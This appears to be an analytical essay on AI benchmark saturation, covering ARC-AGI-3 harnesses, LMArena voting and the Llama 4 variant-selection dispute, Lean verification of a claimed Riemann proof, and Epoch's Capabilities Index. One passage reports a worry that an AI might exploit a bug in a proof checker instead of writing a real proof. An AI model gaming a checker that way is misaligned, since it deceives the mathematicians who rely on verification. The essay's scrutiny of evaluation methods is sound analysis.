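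Romero's preference for fluid intelligence also explains his objection to economic definitions of AGI. He complains that AI companies have redefined AGI as something like doing 80% of an average office worker's job or earning $200 billion in revenue, because the money is in selling to businesses. He replies that any construction crane can do economically relevant work. For those interested in intelligence, he writes, "there is no AGI until ARC-AGI, in all its versions, is saturated". He adds that AGI might not have arrived even then.

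This makes ARC-AGI a necessary but not sufficient condition for AGI. Romero's objection to revenue targets is persuasive, since revenue also depends on prices, competition and marketing. But his own condition has no obvious end point, because ARC Prize builds a new version whenever models catch up with the old one. Romero sees the problem and asks how many more versions anyone can create. Chollet had proposed an answer in 2024, saying that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

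### Is it the model or the harness?

ARC Prize had found that Sol usually understood how a game worked but failed to turn that into a plan. Romero compared this to people who can count but can't keep a long string of numbers in mind. He concluded that getting from 7.8% to 50% was "no longer a question of higher smarts but of scaffolding", by which he meant the harness.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) supported him. ARC Prize's harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its recent moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and had it summarise old material instead of dropping it. Its score on the public games rose from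 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model.

More elaborate harnesses scored higher still. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. Sol reached 95% on the public games this way, though the team reran the games on which it had scored lower at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score for each. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent software had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

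Results on the public games are weak evidence, however, because anyone can study those games while building a harness. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. It also tested a Duke University harness that had been developed on three of the games. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but stayed at 0% on another.

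Chollet distinguished between the two kinds of help, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out a harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. This seems fair, since testers should be able to leave a model's memory switched on if people use it that way. But the scores then measure each company's memory software as well as its model.

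### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores of 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with the provider's harness, which preserves its reasoning. In a run with the provider's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize said it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

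People were still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or around $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Romero was largely right about scaffolding. With the provider's harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with no extra reasoning. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Keeping its earlier thoughts therefore helped Astra more than thinking longer did. But better models also got past 50% without help from scaffolding. On the standard harness, the record rose from Sol's 7.8% to 30.2% for Opus 5 later in July, then to Astra's 62.7%.

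Romero had also said that, by the kind of simple extrapolation "the AI guys like to do", models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 before 2027. They did so in eight weeks. By late November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. In July he had wondered whether the low scores would become a footnote once models had better memories, and this is close to what happened.

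The result is harder to reconcile with his view that AI struggles outside its training data. Astra worked out the rules of games that ARC Prize had never published, in fewer moves than typical successful players. Either the model can handle unfamiliar problems of this kind, or the games were more familiar than they seemed.

### Did the laboratories train on similar games?

A reader made the second argument in a comment on Romero's July post. The reader wrote that AI companies always saturate these benchmarks by building large collections of similar games, so even a score of 100% would be "irrelevant". In the reader's view, intelligence means facing something completely new, and practicing on similar games removes that novelty.

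The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence for this. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 had improved far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 did very well and stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on this genre of game, although his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

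Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad game could be an isolated case, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested. Opus 5 most likely became better at unfamiliar games in general and especially good at games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

It is unclear whether the same is true of Astra. The semi-private games differ from the public ones by design, so practice on copies of the public games should help less than it did with the grids. Skill at the grids has also carried over little in some other recent models. In November, for example, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's near-perfect score must therefore reflect more than practice with grid puzzles, but it could still partly reflect practice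 with games.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in what models can do, but not AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

Romero responded on 4 September. He wrote that Astra had "effectively" saturated ARC-AGI-3, with a fourth version not due until early 2027, and he accepted Chollet's description of the model as a step change. He said he would respect the model's power by "not babbling about meaningless tests", and asked what effect it would have on the real world. He didn't conclude that AGI had arrived, which is consistent with his warning in July that "we may have to wait" even after saturation. But in July he had also called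 ARC-AGI-3 a personal favourite, and the best reasons for trusting the benchmark less would have been the harness and the possibility of training on similar games, neither of which his September post discusses.

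## Once tests are saturated, can people judge models by impression?

When the standard tests no longer separate the best models, people can still judge a model by the impression it makes in use, without a scored test. This is called vibes-based evaluation. Some people preferred it even before the tests were saturated. Willison (2024) quotes the journalist Benj Edwards, who thought "vibemarking" was a better way to judge new language models than benchmarks.

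In June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses far more computing power on each question. In *OpenAI o3-Pro Is So Good That I Can’t Tell How Good*, Romero (2025) asked readers for one question that would distinguish the best mathematician in the world from the thousandth best. He argued that a layman can't come up with one. Anyone can find a question that both mathematicians can answer, or one that neither can, such as the Riemann hypothesis, but only someone close to their level could find one that separates them. He thought that telling the best AI model from the second best was becoming the same kind of problem.

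Romero wrote that benchmarks "barely work", though some were not yet saturated and deserved more attention. The alternative was to judge models by "vibes and taste", but he didn't trust his own. He said that mathematics and code were beyond him, that his physics stopped at thermodynamics, and that he didn't consider writing an adequate test. He concluded that most readers can only "curate our trust", by choosing whose reports to believe. He predicted that eventually only the very best people in each field will be able to evaluate AI, and that after that AI will be the best judge of AI. The free part of the post ends with "But, wait", so he may qualify this in the paid part.

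### Hylak's planning test

Ben Hylak, a co-founder of the software company Raindrop, inspired the post. He had used o3-pro for a week before its release. In *God is hungry for Context*, he and his co-founder Gauba report that no simple question showed how good it was. They then gathered the history of their planning meetings, all their goals and some voice memos, and asked for a plan. The plan from o3 was plausible, but the one from o3-pro had targets, timelines and instructions on what to cut, and it changed how they thought about the company's future.

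This is weak evidence because it is only one comparison, they apparently knew which model had written which plan, and a plan that impresses two founders can still fail. Hylak also found that o3 did better on some database questions. The blog post *o3 Turns Pro* describes o3-pro's answers as "definitely" better than o3's, but says they took fifteen minutes or more, and that waiting for them disrupted the author's work.

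Still, unlike Romero's layman, Hylak and Gauba knew their own company better than either model did, so they could recognise a plan that fitted it without being able to write one as good. Romero's thought experiment leaves out this kind of knowledge, which many ordinary users have about their own work.

### What the numbers can show

Romero gives o3's score on competition mathematics as 90% and o3-pro's as 93%, and calls the difference negligible. The statistics support him. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

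√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of problems. On 30 independent problems, the number in one year's two AIME papers, a score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 30), or about 5.5 percentage points. The gap between 90% and 93% is a single problem.

Suppose the true gap really is three points, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting it while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The usual formula gives

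n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.93 × 0.07) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,350

problems for each model. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Giving both models the same problems can reduce the total, because then only the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't carry any information. If these made up 5% of the test, about 430 problems would do, which is still more than fourteen years of AIME papers.

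Romero treats the coding ratings in the same way. o3's 2517 and o3-pro's 2748 put them level with the 400th and 159th best human competitors, and he asks readers whether they could tell the two apart. By reading the code, most could not. But under the Elo formula, which chess also uses, the stronger player's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where *d* is the difference in rating. A difference of 231 points gives 79%. If the ratings are accurate, about two dozen contests would usually be enough to show which model is stronger, and the person keeping score wouldn't have to understand any of the programs. In the same way, a layman who can't examine two mathematicians can still count which of them wins more competitions. He needs good problems and a reliable way of marking them, and other people can supply both.

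### Impressions by the thousand

Enough impressions can also add up to a measurement. Human testers preferred o3-pro's answers to o3's 64% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Romero remarked that the testers might not be able to explain their preference.

LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and now just Arena, collects such preferences from the public. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Averaging each model's wins would overrate models that had faced weak opponents, so LMArena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model one score and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores, as in the Elo formula. LMArena calculates the scores that best fit all the votes together. If voters prefer A to B 64% of the time, and B to C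 64% of the time, A should be about 200 points above C and win 76% of their contests, even if no one has compared the two directly.

Tens of thousands of votes make the scores precise, but the top models are now very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site, put Claude Fable 5 first on 7 September with 1507 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, had 1505. A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of the time. On 23 November, IT之家 listed Opus 4.6 and the new Claude Fable 5.2 both at 1503. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527, so voters should prefer it to either of them only about 53% of the time.

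Romero's argument would predict these near-ties. Voters may be unable to recognise the better answer, or their requests may be too easy to reveal the difference, as Hylak's first questions were. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026), a member of Arena's staff, includes satisfying expert users among the areas where models still fall short despite rising scores.

### Llama 4 and the best of 27

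A company can also tune a model to make a good impression. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and two days later Romero called the launch "a PR disaster". He mentioned the rush, an unreleased model and "unconfirmed" rumours of contamination. The next day, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version Meta had customised to suit human preferences, and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection, added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard, and changed its rules.

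So Romero was right to be careful about the rumours, because LMArena confirmed a different problem. Public votes have no answer key to leak, but a company can raise its score just by finding out what voters like.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena's rules made this easier for large companies. They analysed two million contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A company could test many versions and publish only the best one's score. Google's and OpenAI's models had each taken part in about 20% of all contests, which gave the two companies far more data on what people ask and prefer.

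LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena's policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Cohere, where many of the paper's authors work, had itself tested nine. LMArena calculated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

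That figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 27 copies of one model and a standard error of 5 points on each score, the luckiest copy would score about 10 points too high, and further votes would correct it. But variants of a model usually differ. Picking the winner then selects the variant that voters actually like best, and more votes won't remove that gain. LMArena considers this good because it helps companies find their best models. It is good only to the extent that voters prefer the answers that are actually better, which Llama 4 gives us reason to doubt.

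Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of LMArena data. Raising that data's share of the training set from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that live voters would respond the same way. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, though ArenaHard's questions do resemble those that LMArena's users ask.

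LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had another 2,000 votes. But it continued to publish results only for publicly available models, whereas Singh and colleagues wanted every private score published.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

Romero's prediction that humans will drop out as judges assumes that judging an answer takes about as much skill as producing it, but in mathematics it can take less. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Romero had used the hypothesis as an example of a question nobody could answer. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, and nobody yet understands it as a whole.

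A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the theorem's statement, which came from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several separately written programs then checked every step. One checked the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's log of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

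Experts still have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. They also have to trust the checking programs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen one try unless asked. His remedy, which the Riemann check used, is a checker that has itself been proved unable to accept a false theorem.

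This also weakens Romero's thought experiment. A layman can now copy a famous open problem, give it to two models and use a program to check whether either has solved it. Epoch AI's collection of open Erdős conjectures already works this way. However, the method tests a model only when the model works alone, and Alpöge worked with Claude throughout. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse".

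Romero's view seems to have shifted. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) wrote that "now we know it's true", even without knowing how or why. He relied on the checkers for this, not on anyone's taste. He also gave mathematicians a new role as interpreters between humanity and the machine, since only they could make sense of such results, if anyone could.

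### Work that no program can check

Most work can't be written as a theorem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. For some practical work, testers can set longer tasks with checkable results, as METR does for its time horizons. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* covers areas such as finance and software, and in October 2026 seven leading models from different companies scored between 53.5% and 68.9% on its combined index. Such tests still show differences between models, and a specialist who can recognize a correct result can write them without being able to outperform the model.

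Hylak's plan also falls outside this, because nobody could mark it right or wrong at the time. AI judges are one way to handle such cases, as Romero expected. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, used one to examine a famous informal test in which the programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Castillo had seven models draw eight animals on six vehicles. If companies had trained for the test, the pelican on the bicycle should have stood out, but it didn't. People also have to check the AI judge, which they can partly do by giving it cases whose answers they already know. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) describes a growing body of research on the competence, bias and reliability of both human and artificial judges.

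### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets more out of the benchmarks that already exist. As Epoch AI explains, each benchmark is informative only while models are in the middle of its range, so the index joins about 40 of them, easy and hard, on one scale. It assumes that every model has a single capability, *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which in its standard form is

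score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. A model far above it scores close to 100%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. A computer estimates all these numbers together from the known scores. Two models that took different tests can then be compared through other models that took both tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

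Epoch AI's index can distinguish between models that LMArena voters rate about the same. It gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 and Opus 4.6 a score of 155.0, and their 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the difference equals about six months of progress, but the two models were practically tied on LMArena in September.

Epoch AI calls the index "saturation-proof", but it still needs some benchmarks that the best models haven't mastered. Fable 5's interval is about twice as wide as o3's, probably because fewer tests are hard enough to place it. The index also reduces ability to one number, and it inherits the faults of its benchmarks, some of which companies may have trained their models for.

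It also doesn't settle the comparison that Romero started from. o3 scores 147.1 and o3-pro 147.5, and each score lies inside the other's confidence interval. The combined benchmarks don't support Romero's claim that there was "no doubt" o3-pro was the best model in the world. The clearest sign that o3-pro was better than o3 is still that people preferred its answers 64% of the time.
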